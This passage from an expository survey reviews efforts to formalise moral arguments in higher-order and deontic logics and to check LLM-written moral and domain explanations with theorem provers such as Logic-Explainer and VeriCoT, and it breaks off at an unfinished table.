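Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, applied this approach to a much-disputed argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. His Principle of Generic Consistency holds that any agent must accept, on pain of self-contradiction, that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. The main steps are:

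1. I act voluntarily for some purpose, so I am an agent.
2. That purpose is good in my eyes.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. Every agent therefore has a right to freedom and well-being.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to combine logics to formalise this. They used Carmo and Jones's system for obligation. Step 3 needs higher-order quantifiers because it covers all purposes. The move from "I" to "every agent" needs a logic of words like "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking, so they used the philosopher David Kaplan's. In Kaplan's logic, a sentence is valid if it is true in every context in which someone could say it. Gewirth claimed that the step from 5 to 6 is purely logical, and the formalisation supports this if we accept Kaplan's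 notion of validity. *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations* reports that the combined logic also handled several versions of Chisholm's example.

The formalisation defines a right in terms of obligation: I have a right to something if it ought to be that nobody interferes with my having it. Nitpick found a model with one individual and two worlds, which shows that the axioms are consistent. Isabelle can verify the entire proof on an ordinary laptop in under a second.

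The proof went through only after they had added three premises that Gewirth had left implicit or stated differently:

- If something is possible, it is obligatory given that it is necessarily good for me. This is a bridge from "good" to "ought", and the argument could not do without one.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it is no longer possible. Taken literally, this makes every obstacle somebody's doing, so if illness makes my well-being impossible, some person must have interfered.
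- If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. This replaces Kant's "ought implies can" and is close to what Gewirth wrote.

As printed, the premise about goodness implies that every possible state of affairs is good for everyone. In Carmo and Jones's logic, nothing is obligatory given an impossible condition. The condition here, that something is necessarily good for me, is defined so that it is true either in all worlds or in none. If it were true in none, it would be impossible and the premise would fail, so it must be true in all. The steps that lead from "my freedom and well-being are good" to "I ought to have them" then also lead from "losing them is good" to "I ought to lose them".

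The printed proof depends on this, because it gets the existence of a good purpose from the premise about goodness. No later step uses steps 1 and 2, so the right would belong to any individual, including one that never acts, although Gewirth's central aim was to derive rights from agency. Neither automatic check could reveal the problem, since the proof is valid and the axioms are consistent in a logic that tolerates conflicting obligations. Trying to prove the opposite conclusion would have revealed it, and LogiKEy tells its users to explore what their theories imply.

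### Kant's universal law as an axiom

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, built on the same encoding of Carmo and Jones's logic. Kant's Formula of Universal Law tells us to act only on a maxim that we can will as a universal law. Singh represents a maxim as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal, such as "when I am short of money, I will make a false promise to repay a loan, to get easy cash". Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, she treats a maxim as wrong if it would defeat its own goal once everyone followed it. If everyone short of money made false promises, lenders would stop lending. The formal version has four parts:

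- A person wills a maxim if they do the act whenever the circumstances hold.
- A maxim is effective for a person if the goal comes about exactly when that person wills it.
- A maxim is not universalizable if, supposing that everyone wills it, it is not effective.
- The axiom: every well-formed maxim that is not universalizable is prohibited.

This adds about 100 lines to the base logic. Nitpick showed that the axiom did not already follow from that logic and was consistent with it. The words "well-formed" exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". These maxims made an earlier version inconsistent. Singh regards this as a small philosophical discovery, since such a maxim couldn't guide anybody's action.

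To measure fidelity to Kant, Singh wrote eight tests based on the philosophical literature. One requires obligations to apply equally to everyone, and another requires the theory to be able to prohibit both natural acts, such as killing, and acts that depend on a convention, such as promising. Her formalisation passed all eight, Moshe Kroy's from 1976 passed two, and the base logic alone passed none. The tests make "faithful to Kant" precise enough to debate, but Singh chose them and developed her system against them, so its perfect score is unsurprising. One test also requires that obligations never contradict each other, which assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether moral dilemmas exist.

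Singh then tested the formalisation on two old problems for Kantians. In the first, critics say that Kant's ban on lying also bans jokes. In the formalisation, both a lie and a joke involve knowingly saying something false, but only the lie has a goal that requires someone to believe it. Singh adds the assumption that if everyone uttered a given falsehood, nobody would believe it. Universal lying then defeats the liar's goal but not the joker's, and Isabelle proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

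In the other problem, a murderer comes to your door and asks where his victim is. Korsgaard argues that the murderer must be hiding his intentions, so your maxim is to lie to a liar, which is permissible. Isabelle proves this conclusion too, but the proof uses only two of the six assumptions: that the murderer's own maxim is well-formed, and that he is at the door. Singh explains in a code comment that the proof doesn't use the common-sense assumptions because they are too weak to yield a prohibition. But failing to prove that something is prohibited does not prove that it is permissible.

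The definition of "well-formed" may explain the odd proof. As printed, it requires that in every world the circumstances hold but the act and the goal do not. This means nobody ever wills a well-formed maxim. The condition "if everyone wills it, it is not effective" is then true of every well-formed maxim, because its first half is never met. The axiom therefore prohibits all of them, including the ones about joking and about lying to the murderer. If the code matches the printed definitions, Isabelle could prove these permissible only because the assumptions contradict the axiom, and anything follows from a contradiction. Singh presumably meant that the circumstances should not guarantee the act or the goal, which requires only some worlds where the circumstances hold and the act and the goal do not. The error is easy to fix but hard to spot in a page of formulas.

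A repaired version would still depend on how someone words the maxim. "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get easy money" passes the test, because a few lying John Does would not destroy trust. Singh has no formal criterion for excluding morally irrelevant details such as a name, and she calls this a limitation. She also discusses a maxim whose circumstance is being a man, whose act is marrying a man and whose goal is a shared life. Critics say it fails because sexual reproduction would end if everyone adopted it. Kantians answer that the real circumstance is loving a man, not being one, and that the maxim then passes. The logic gives the right result only after a person who understands marriage has chosen the right description.

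### Side effects and intentions

Some moral principles are about what an agent intends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned this into four conditions that a prover can check:

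- The act is not forbidden.
- Its net benefit exceeds a set threshold.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They list a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have been in the situation at all, but leave it out because reasoning about what someone would have preferred is hard to automate.

The researchers count a harm as a means if the good effect no longer occurs once every formula that mentions the things involved in the harm is deleted. They tested this definition on two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first, you can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. If we delete that person from the description, switching still saves the two, so the death is a side effect. In the second, you can stop the trolley only by pushing the third person in front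 of it. If we delete that person, nothing stops the trolley, so the death is a means. The program permitted switching and rejected pushing, as the doctrine of double effect requires. Each case took fewer than 40 formulas to describe, and each check took about a second or less.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that the definition is "far from perfect". If someone breaks a window with a bat, the method tests whether the blow was the means by deleting both the bat and the window. It gives the correct answer, but for the wrong reason, since there is no window left to break.

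Finding out what an agent intends is a harder problem. In the trolley cases, the programmers stipulated an obligation to save the two people, and the program derived the intention from that. For real systems, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a dog or a person. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs. The acts and consequences are the same, yet only the other car satisfies the doctrine. They conclude that we can't verify a system's compliance if we can see only its inputs and outputs. We could ask the system what it intends, but then we would rely on its honesty. Similarly, if a language model writes "the harm is only a side effect, which I do not intend", a logic checker can use the sentence as a premise but can't test whether it is true.

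The original four conditions also wrongly forbid self-sacrifice, because someone who jumps in front of the trolley to save two strangers uses a death as a means. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes a revised doctrine with an exception for agents who know that the harm falls only on themselves. This exception requires a logic that can distinguish an agent's beliefs about itself as itself from its beliefs about someone who happens to be that agent.

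### Compiling "unless"

Experts have found narrow practical rules easier to formalise. To write SLEEC rules (short for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural"), philosophers, lawyers and other specialists agree on plain-language norms for a particular robot, then revise them until the conflicts they find are gone. Under one rule, a care robot in a nursing home should open the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, it should instead leave the curtains closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

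Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated such rules into ordinary propositional logic. They first had to decide what "unless" means. It is tempting to read "she attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" as also implying that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome. But a speaker can add "and if she is in Rome, she may join remotely" without contradiction, so the implication is only a suggestion. "A unless B" therefore means just "if not B, then A", and "A unless B, in which case C" adds "if B, then C". The curtain rule becomes three conditionals:

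- asked ∧ dressed → open
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → keep closed ∧ explain
- asked ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → open

Since the experts have already listed the exceptions and their order, defeasible logic is unnecessary. In the worst case, working out what a set of such rules entails is as hard as testing validity in propositional logic, but any standard solver can handle a rule of this size.

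The translation treats "open" and "keep closed" as unrelated obligations, so if one rule required opening the curtains and another required keeping them closed, a solver would find no contradiction unless someone added a formula to rule out having both obligations. Troquard and colleagues also wrote the rule in Prolog, a logic programming language in which "not dressed" means that the program can't show that the user is dressed. If the robot's camera failed, the Prolog version would treat a calm user as undressed and keep the curtains closed, while the propositional version would yield neither duty.

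### Do moral reasons follow rules?

All these projects assume that general rules can capture moral reasons. Moral particularists, such as the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, deny this. Dancy argues that a consideration that favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. For example, the distress it would cause is usually a reason not to tell someone something. But suppose that a man has bullied a colleague for years without realising what it did to her. Hearing about it would distress him, and this is arguably part of the reason to tell him, because he ought to feel bad. If so, the rule "we should not cause distress" is wrong about his case, because it treats his distress as a reason for silence, even if the rule is defeasible and other reasons outweigh it.

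John Horty, whose gambling example made trouble for KD, has an answer. He treats reasons as defaults, which are rules of the form "if A, then normally B". A is a reason for B only when A is true and the default is in force. A stronger default can defeat a weaker one, but a default can also be excluded, which means that it drops out and has no weight at all. In this style, we could write for Ana and the bully:

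- If telling someone would distress them, normally don't tell them.
- If the distress would be deserved remorse, exclude the previous default.
- If telling someone would cause deserved remorse, normally tell them.

These rules make Ana's distress a reason for silence, but they give no such reason in the bully's case, where his remorse counts in favour of telling him. The results differ only because the facts do. So even if Dancy is right that the force of a consideration changes from case to case, there may still be general rules, because a fixed set of defaults can produce the change.

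The reply answers only part of the objection. Horty shows that defaults can describe any cases we have already thought about, but not that a finite list of defaults will give the right answer in a new case. The doctrine of double effect gained its exception for self-sacrifice only after someone noticed a case that the doctrine got wrong, and a particularist will say that there will always be more such exceptions. Somebody also has to judge that the bully's remorse is deserved and that this excludes the ordinary rule, and the defaults record that judgement without providing a way to make it.

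The dispute affects how to read a checker's report. If a model writes that Ana's distress counts against telling her, a checker will need a rule that connects distress to silence. A particularist could accept the reason in Ana's case but reject every general rule about distress. The only premise left would be "if telling Ana would distress her, I ought not to tell her", which restates the argument. A model's answers can also treat distress as a reason to stay silent in Ana's case and to speak in the bully's without contradiction, unless they state or imply a rule that covers both.

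## Experiments that formalise written moral explanations

In the projects above, people wrote the formulas. A language model can also write them, which makes it possible to check far more text. In the experiments described here, a language model translates a moral explanation into formulas, and a solver or theorem prover searches for a proof. If there is none, the language model revises the explanation and tries again.

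### Moral statements in Prolog

*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes Logic-Explainer, an early system of this kind built around OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Given a sentence about something morally unacceptable, such as "I crushed the frog", the system must name the norm that the act violates and explain why. The sentences came from ETHICS, a collection of everyday moral scenarios, and three annotators labelled them with six kinds of violation, including those of care, fairness and authority. The researchers tested the system on 166 easy sentences and 145 hard ones.

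For the frog, the researchers supplied the rule that doing physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care. GPT-3.5 predicted which norm the act violated, wrote supporting facts (a frog is an animal, crushing is compression, and compression is a pushing force), and translated them into Prolog. A solver then worked backwards from each possible violation to find facts that would establish it. If it arrived at the violation GPT-3.5 had predicted, the explanation counted as valid. If not, the system kept only the facts the solver had used, prompted GPT-3.5 for the missing premises, and let it change its prediction.

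None of the facts about the frog states that a pushing force is physical harm. The solver connects the two using word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. "Pushing force" and "physical harm" have a similarity of 0.823, and the solver treats anything above 0.5 as a possible match. This allows for differences in wording, but it makes "valid" a looser term than in logic, since the same match would also count pushing a dog on a swing as physical harm.

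Before any revision, the solver verified 40.4% of the explanations for easy statements and 31.7% for hard ones. After three rounds of revision, it verified 65.1% and 55.2%. Human evaluators examined a sample of the invalid explanations and found that about 82% lacked a plausible premise and the rest contained no recognisable argument.

The system's moral answers improved much less. The researchers scored them with F1, which penalises both wrong labels and missed ones and has a maximum of 100. On easy statements, F1 rose from 52.8 to 57.6. On hard ones, revision produced many more proofs, but F1 rose only from 58.3 to 58.6, while humans scored 83.4.

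In one example, GPT-3.5 guessed that the statement "I left from the prison without checking out" violated the norm of authority. Its first explanation had two premises: prison is an institution of authority, and checking out keeps everyone safe. The solver found no proof. GPT-3.5 then wrote seven premises, of which the solver needed three: leaving without permission breaks prison rules, it can count as disobedience towards the staff, and it can be seen as a challenge to the justice system. GPT-3.5 kept its guess but dropped both original premises. None of its explanations addressed the possibility that the speaker might be a visitor who forgot to sign out.

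Quan and colleagues also used Logic-Explainer to build a public collection of explanations. They gave it the correct moral violation and had it construct an explanation that led to that violation. The solver verified 247 of 311 explanations within four rounds, and the researchers completed the other 64 by hand. This is a sensible way to build a dataset, but it produces post-hoc rationalizations by design, and the solver verified most of them.

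### The same explanations in different logics

Farjami and colleagues made the logic itself a variable. They used the LogiKEy method to run four logics in Isabelle: first-order logic, KD, Åqvist's system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic. Their procedure has four stages:

1. Translate: a language model turns the premises, the explanation and the conclusion into formulas of the chosen logic, and sketches a proof.
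2. Check: Isabelle tests whether the formulas are well-formed and whether the premises and explanation contradict one another.
3. Prove: Isabelle's automatic tools try to derive the conclusion.
4. Refine: if they fail, the language model receives the failed step, describes the gap and rewrites the explanation.

The cycle could repeat at most three times. The researchers ran it with GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model on a new set of 103 cases called BENR (Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning). Forty-seven cases involve reasoning typical of bioethics: some require deriving a single reason from a principle, others involve conflicts within or between principles, and 13 concern euthanasia. The other 56 cover classical logic, common sense, default assumptions, and the relations between notions such as obligation and permission.

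The researchers supplied an explanation for each case. The models translated and revised these explanations, so the experiment didn't test reasons a model gave for its own verdict.

The table gives the share of cases that ended with a valid explanation.

| Logic | All cases, GPT-4o | All cases, DeepSeek | Bioethics, GPT-4o | Bioethics, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.8% | 42.7% | 12.8% | 14.9% |
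| KD | 77.7% | 76.7% | 76.6% | 68.1% |
| System E | 51.5% | 60.2% | 38.3% | 53.2% |
| Carmo and Jones | 74.8% | 61.2% | 83.0% | 66.0% |

KD with GPT-4o had the best overall result, at 77.67%. First-order logic did best on common sense, succeeding in 8 of 10 cases with GPT-4o and 9 of 10 with DeepSeek, but it failed in most of the bioethical cases. The main problem was that "is a reason for" became an ordinary predicate with no logical connection to "ought", so the models had to supply that connection themselves. Syntax errors affected only 2.9% of first-order logic's cases with GPT-4o and 3.9% with DeepSeek, and only KD with GPT-4o had a lower rate, at 1.9%.

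Coarse translations probably explain part of why KD did so well despite its trouble with conflicting duties and duties that apply after a wrong. The models were told to use a single letter for each action or concept, so a whole clause such as "the life-saving benefit is a reason to treat" could become one letter, r. If t stands for treating the patient, adding the single premise r → Ot then completes the proof. The first-order translations split each sentence into events, agents and objects, and all of these had to match. A translation that leaves out more detail can make a proof easier to find without making the argument any better.

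### The patient with a fever

The case of the confused, feverish patient who refuses life-saving treatment shows what the refinement stage does to an argument. Its moral premises are that you should respect others' autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The explanation has four steps:

1. Respect for autonomy would normally make the refusal a reason not to treat.
2. Because wellbeing is good, the chance to save the patient's life is a reason to treat.
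3. The patient isn't mentally competent, so the refusal is not an autonomous decision.
4. The reason not to treat is therefore undercut, and the reason to treat remains.

The conclusion is that you ought to give the treatment. "Undercut" means the refusal stops counting as a reason at all, like an excluded default in Horty's system.

This explanation omits the premise that an unopposed reason creates an obligation, though most readers would accept the explanation as complete. That premise isn't true in general. If a joke is funny and would embarrass nobody, you have a reason to tell it and no reason not to, but you don't have to tell it.

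When the first proofs failed, GPT-4o added different statements to the explanation depending on the logic. In first-order logic, it added that the refusal is normally a reason not to treat, unless the patient lacks competence. In system E, it added that a refusal which isn't autonomous is not a valid reason against treatment. Both additions largely repeat steps 3 and 4, and neither leads to an obligation. In KD, it added that you ought to treat if the opposing reason is undercut and the life-saving benefit is "the primary consideration". This does lead to an obligation, but nothing in the explanation establishes that the benefit is the primary consideration. GPT-4o did not end up with a valid explanation of the case in any of these three logics.

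GPT-4o's explanation added the premise that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to promote wellbeing through life-saving treatment "takes precedence". This can be written as O(t/n), where t means "treatment is given" and n means "the refusal is not autonomous". In Carmo and Jones's logic, the obligation to treat follows from O(t/n) once n is settled, so the reasons in steps 1 and 2 are no longer needed.

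The repair also changed the argument. In the original, the refusal didn't count as a reason, but in the repaired version an obligation to treat takes precedence, which suggests that some reason against treatment remains. The new premise is also open to objection. A patient might have signed a refusal of the same treatment while healthy and now repeat that refusal in a fever. The premise requires treatment because the present refusal isn't autonomous, but many doctors would think that the earlier decision should stand.

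Farjami and colleagues acknowledge that each revision is only one possible way of completing the proof. They didn't explore the alternatives systematically or assess whether a person would find the chosen revisions natural.

### Recovering an argument from a text

Refinement relies on a language model to work out which premises an argument needs. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested a related skill. They used a language model to extract arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Expert reviewers then removed about a third of them, for instance because the premises didn't justify the conclusion. A model had to recover either the conclusion from the source passage and premises ("forward" questions) or the premises from the passage and conclusion ("backward"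 questions). An LLM judge compared the answers with the reference arguments.

Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect. All of them did better on backward questions, by about 0.08 on average, probably because the passage contained the premises.

Some of the lost points had little to do with reasoning. Models listed several conclusions when the reference had one, or split "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two claims, which the judge failed to match with the original. The researchers therefore changed the instructions and tested five models again. Telling the models how many premises to find raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on backward questions from 0.51 to 0.66, and several others improved by similar amounts. A short explanation of what counts as an argument also helped most models.

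All five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 under the conditions that suited each best. These scores exaggerate the effect of format and framing because the researchers chose the conditions after seeing the results. A safer estimate comes from giving every model the same instructions, which raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the judge agreed only moderately with a human rater and no human experts took the test.

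In another experiment, the researchers removed the source passage from the forward questions. Scores barely fell, and some rose. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by between 0.13 and 0.27. The models had apparently already learned these standard arguments. This is a concern for automatic repair, because a model asked what a paragraph leaves out may supply the textbook premise instead of the one the writer relied on.

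Even an argument that passes expert review can fail a logic checker. One of the reference arguments has these premises, slightly shortened:

- False belief is bad in itself.
- Deception and promise-breaking cause false beliefs or attempt to.
- Acts that cause something bad in itself are wrong unless an overriding factor defeats this.

The conclusion is that deception and promise-breaking are wrong even when they cause no pain or loss of pleasure. But a lie that nobody believes attempts to cause a false belief without causing one, so the last premise doesn't apply to it. The conclusion also omits the exception for overriding factors. The argument is therefore invalid, although a philosophy student could easily repair it.

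In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) tested open models on deductive moral reasoning, which works out what follows from given premises, and on abductive moral reasoning, which looks for a plausible explanation or supporting premise. The models were weaker at abductive reasoning, which is a further reason for caution because Logic-Explainer depends on it to find missing premises. Galatolo and colleagues also doubt that such reasoning can always be matched to formulas unambiguously.

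### Repairing an argument and auditing it

An explanation can be refined until it has a proof and still be bad reasoning. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, a chapter on argument analysis, gives an example from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued that nobody would be shocked by sterilising a woman after her twentieth child, so we can lower the number until we achieve population control. The chapter calls this an apparent fallacy, but the argument needs little more to be valid than the premise that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a milder one that matters to society. A program that adds premises until the proof succeeds could add that one and validate Hardin's argument.

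The procedure could validate almost any argument because, as Jacquette observed, adding an if-then sentence that restates an argument always makes it valid. A consistency check would then rule out only arguments whose premises are contradictory or exclude the conclusion. So the failure of KD with GPT-4o in 23 of the 103 BENR cases mostly showed the limits of the translation, the prover and the three permitted revisions, not that those 23 explanations were worse than the other 80.

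Auditing an explanation means checking it as written, while repairing it means changing it until it passes. The final success rate measures repair. An audit needs the number of explanations that passed before any revision, which Farjami and colleagues don't report, but their averages allow a rough estimate. The 80 successful cases for KD with GPT-4o needed 0.60 revisions on average, or 48 in total. Each case could have at most three, so between 16 and 48 of them needed revision. Between 32 and 64 of the 103 explanations therefore passed without any. The same calculation for the bioethical cases gives between 11 and 27 out of 47.

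In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) tested Faithful-Refiner, the system that Farjami and colleagues extended, on three sets of 100 human-written explanations about everyday situations and science. With DeepSeek-V3, the share of valid explanations rose from 41% on the first pass to 95% after refinement in one set, from 17% to 90% in another, and from 7% to 73% in the hardest, where the explanations supported correct answers to elementary science questions. A low first-pass rate is therefore normal even for decent explanations, because people leave out what they expect readers to know.

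A first attempt may also fail because of a translation error, so a prover's verdict on it is evidence about the argument only after someone has ruled that out. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes a manual check of formalizations from the set of everyday situations. In 24% of the problems, the first formalization was correct but failed at least one automatic check. Refinement fixed 16% of the problems and broke another 8% that had been correct.

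For an audit, a system should save the original text and the first set of formulas, and record why the first proof failed: bad syntax, a mistranslation, a contradiction, a missing premise or a time limit. It should also list every premise it added and every sentence it dropped or reworded. For the feverish patient, the record would show that the original had no step from an unopposed reason to an obligation, that GPT-4o added one, and that the new premise used precedence where the original had an undercut. For the prison example, it would show that neither original premise remained.

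Running the same procedure on the opposite conclusion would also help. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) use a single prompt to request two chains of reasoning from the same premise, one leading to the claim and the other to a neutral or contradictory one. They use the second chain to test whether their system selects the right premises. A moral checker could use it as a control. If a model can complete a proof that you ought to treat the patient and another that you ought not to, by adding equally plausible premises, neither proof gives much support to its conclusion. This control may be more necessary for stronger models, which should be better at finding plausible premises for either side.

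Some evidence suggests that the added premises usually contribute something to the argument. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024) describes Explanation-Refiner, the predecessor of Faithful-Refiner. Human evaluators found that few of its refined explanations merely repeated the premise and conclusion, although more did so as the explanations grew more complex. About 2% of the refined explanations in one set contained a false sentence, such as the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, when snakes are tetrapods and have none. The evaluators could check these explanations against known facts, but there is no comparable way to check whether a duty to treat always overrides a refusal that is not autonomous.

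*ReviewScore* (2025) reconstructs arguments from peer reviews of scientific papers. Once a solver has confirmed that a reconstruction is valid, an LLM judge checks whether it is faithful to the original, and the system tries again if it isn't. This added check might have caught the switch from undercutting to precedence, but the judge has the same weaknesses as the language models described earlier.

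An experiment by De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, gives little support to the idea that better arguments lead to better moral judgments. They took dilemmas from classic novels and used the solver Z3 to confirm that either duty could be fulfilled alone, but not both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. They then trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to write arguments that it rated highly itself. Its verdicts became steadier. On difficult cases from another test, swapping the order of the options changed 6.6% of them, down from 14.3%. But the model sided with the narrator about as often as before, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Because the model judged the arguments and Z3 never checked them, this is only indirect evidence about proof-based refinement, but it agrees with Logic-Explainer's results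 on the hard statements.

The best defence of repair is that it makes hidden premises explicit. *The Problem of Missing Premises* quotes the textbook author Stephen Thomas, who argues that once an argument is valid, all doubt about its inferences becomes doubt about its premises, where we can examine it. This is a real advantage, because the objection about the patient's signed refusal was easy to raise once GPT-4o had stated a general premise. A doctor who had read only the original explanation might never have thought of the objection.

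However, refuting an added premise doesn't necessarily refute the original argument. Hardin might have rejected the sweeping rule about extreme cases and still defended his conclusion about sterilisation. Philosophers often handle this by charitably reconstructing an argument in its most convincing form. Jacquette thinks this is justified only if people who leave premises out are usually able to give good arguments and intend to. An auditor can't assume this about a language model, because the audit is meant to find out whether the model argues well.

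We should therefore treat an added premise as a testable guess about what the argument relied on. If a model has written that the feverish patient should be treated, we can ask it about the patient who signed a refusal while healthy. If it advises against treating that patient, it doesn't consistently apply the premise that completed the proof.

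## Step-by-step checking of reasoning in law, medicine and logic puzzles

Researchers have tested the most developed checkers on tax law, biomedicine and artificial puzzles rather than ethics. Questions in these fields have known answers, so the tests can measure whether reasoning that passes a check is more likely to end in the right answer, which is rarely possible with moral questions. These checkers also examine the reasoning a model wrote while working out its own answer, whereas in the bioethics experiment the researchers supplied the explanations.

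### How VeriCoT checks a chain of thought

VeriCoT, the checker that Feng and colleagues built, keeps a list of established formulas, which starts out empty. It goes through a chain of thought in order and does the following with each step:

1. Formalise: a language model translates the step into first-order logic. It first tries to use only the names and predicates that earlier steps introduced. If these aren't enough, it declares new ones and tries again, up to three times.
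2. Test for contradiction: if the established formulas entail that the step is false, the checker records an error and moves on.
3. Test for entailment: if the established formulas entail the step, the step joins the list.
4. Find a premise: otherwise, a language model proposes supporting premises from the question, a source document or common sense. The checker translates them and discards any that contradict the list. If the step follows from what remains, the premises and the step join the list.

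An LLM judge can then check the added premises. If a premise comes from a document, the judge is given the document and checks whether the text supports the premise. A common-sense premise has no source document, so the judge checks only whether it is acceptable in context.

A step can fail in three ways. It is a "contradiction" if it conflicts with the established formulas. It is "ungrounded" if the checker could not find consistent premises that entail it. It is "untranslatable" if it can't be expressed in the logic the program supports, or if its translation still has syntax errors after several attempts. The whole chain fails if any step fails.

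Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a claim for benefits. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the document says that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The chain's first step repeats the facts about Charlie, so its supporting premise is identical to the step. The second step, that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023, needs the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The third step, that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies, follows from the document's rule, which covers anyone under 21 who lives with a parent. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then needs no further premise.

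The labels "contradiction" and "ungrounded" are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues write that if the second step had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, the checker would have reported a contradiction. But the common-sense premise only sets a maximum of 18, and an age of 14 is compatible with both statements. By the algorithm's definitions, the step would be ungrounded unless some other premise set a minimum age. Someone who read in the report that the step was a contradiction would look for two conflicting statements instead of a missing reason.

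### What a pass or a failure tells us

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three sets of questions. ProofWriter asks about small artificial worlds with explicit rules, BioASQ pairs biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA covers United States tax law. The checker used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to translate reasoning into formal logic and find premises.

The last column of the table can be calculated from the others. On ProofWriter, for example, 75.8% of all chains had the right answer, and 42.5% had the right answer and passed the check, so 33.3% had the right answer but failed. That is 61% of the 54.8% of chains that failed.

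| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers overall | Right answers among failed chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

Feng and colleagues call passing the check a strong predictor of a correct answer. That is true of ProofWriter, whose questions describe artificial worlds and state every rule. There, passed chains were right far more often than failed ones. In biomedicine, they were right only about four percentage points more often, and since only about 86 chains passed, the difference could easily be chance. In tax law, the difference was about eight points, with about 56 passes.

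A failure is an even weaker sign of a wrong answer. In both biomedicine and tax law, about four answers with a failed chain were right for each one that was wrong. The check may still have caught a real error in those cases, because a right answer can follow bad reasoning. A reader therefore has to look at the failed step before drawing any conclusion from it.

One of the published failures, from ProofWriter, concerns a mouse that eats a tiger. The chain reaches the correct conclusion that the mouse visits a rabbit, but it includes the claim that nothing else in this world eats anything. The rules don't imply this claim, so the checker correctly labelled that step ungrounded. The flaw is harmless because the argument doesn't need the claim.

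A biomedical chain of reasoning had a more serious flaw. Its premise was that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and its conclusion was that the channels could deliver large therapeutic molecules. The checker reported a contradiction only after adding the common-sense premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons. So even a reported contradiction can depend on a premise that the writer never stated.

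In the third example, a chain of reasoning about tax included the remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications". The translator could not express a possibility in the supported logic, so the step was untranslatable. A moral argument is likely to contain many such remarks, since thoughts like "this might hurt her" and "she would probably want to know" are an ordinary part of deciding what to do.

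Nearly all the passes depended on added premises. Without premise generation, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. The LLM judge accepted 93.0% of the common-sense premises in biomedicine and 83.9% in tax law, and rated about a fifth of all common-sense premises unnecessary. The added premises therefore deserve as much attention as the verdict.

### Checking while the model is still writing

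VeriCoT checks a chain of reasoning only after it is finished, when an early mistake may already have affected every later step. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each step before the model writes the next. The model must divide each step into the context it uses, the background assumptions it relies on, and a new conclusion. A language model translates these parts into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the context and assumptions entail the conclusion.

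Each step s then receives a score:

- score(s) = λ × fidelity(s) + (1 − λ) × verification(s)

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the given facts, any common-sense assumptions are acceptable, and everything is consistent, and 0 otherwise. Premises may not come from the question, which stops a model from assuming what it is supposed to show. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if the solver refutes it or the translation never becomes valid code. A step the solver can't decide gets partial credit.

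If the step's score and the average so far are both high enough, the model continues. Otherwise, the system sends the model a short report of what went wrong, and the model rewrites the chain from that step.

Hu and colleagues tried this with seven models on eight sets of questions. The results varied widely:

| Model and questions | Unverified steps, before → after | Right answers, before → after |
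|---|---|---|
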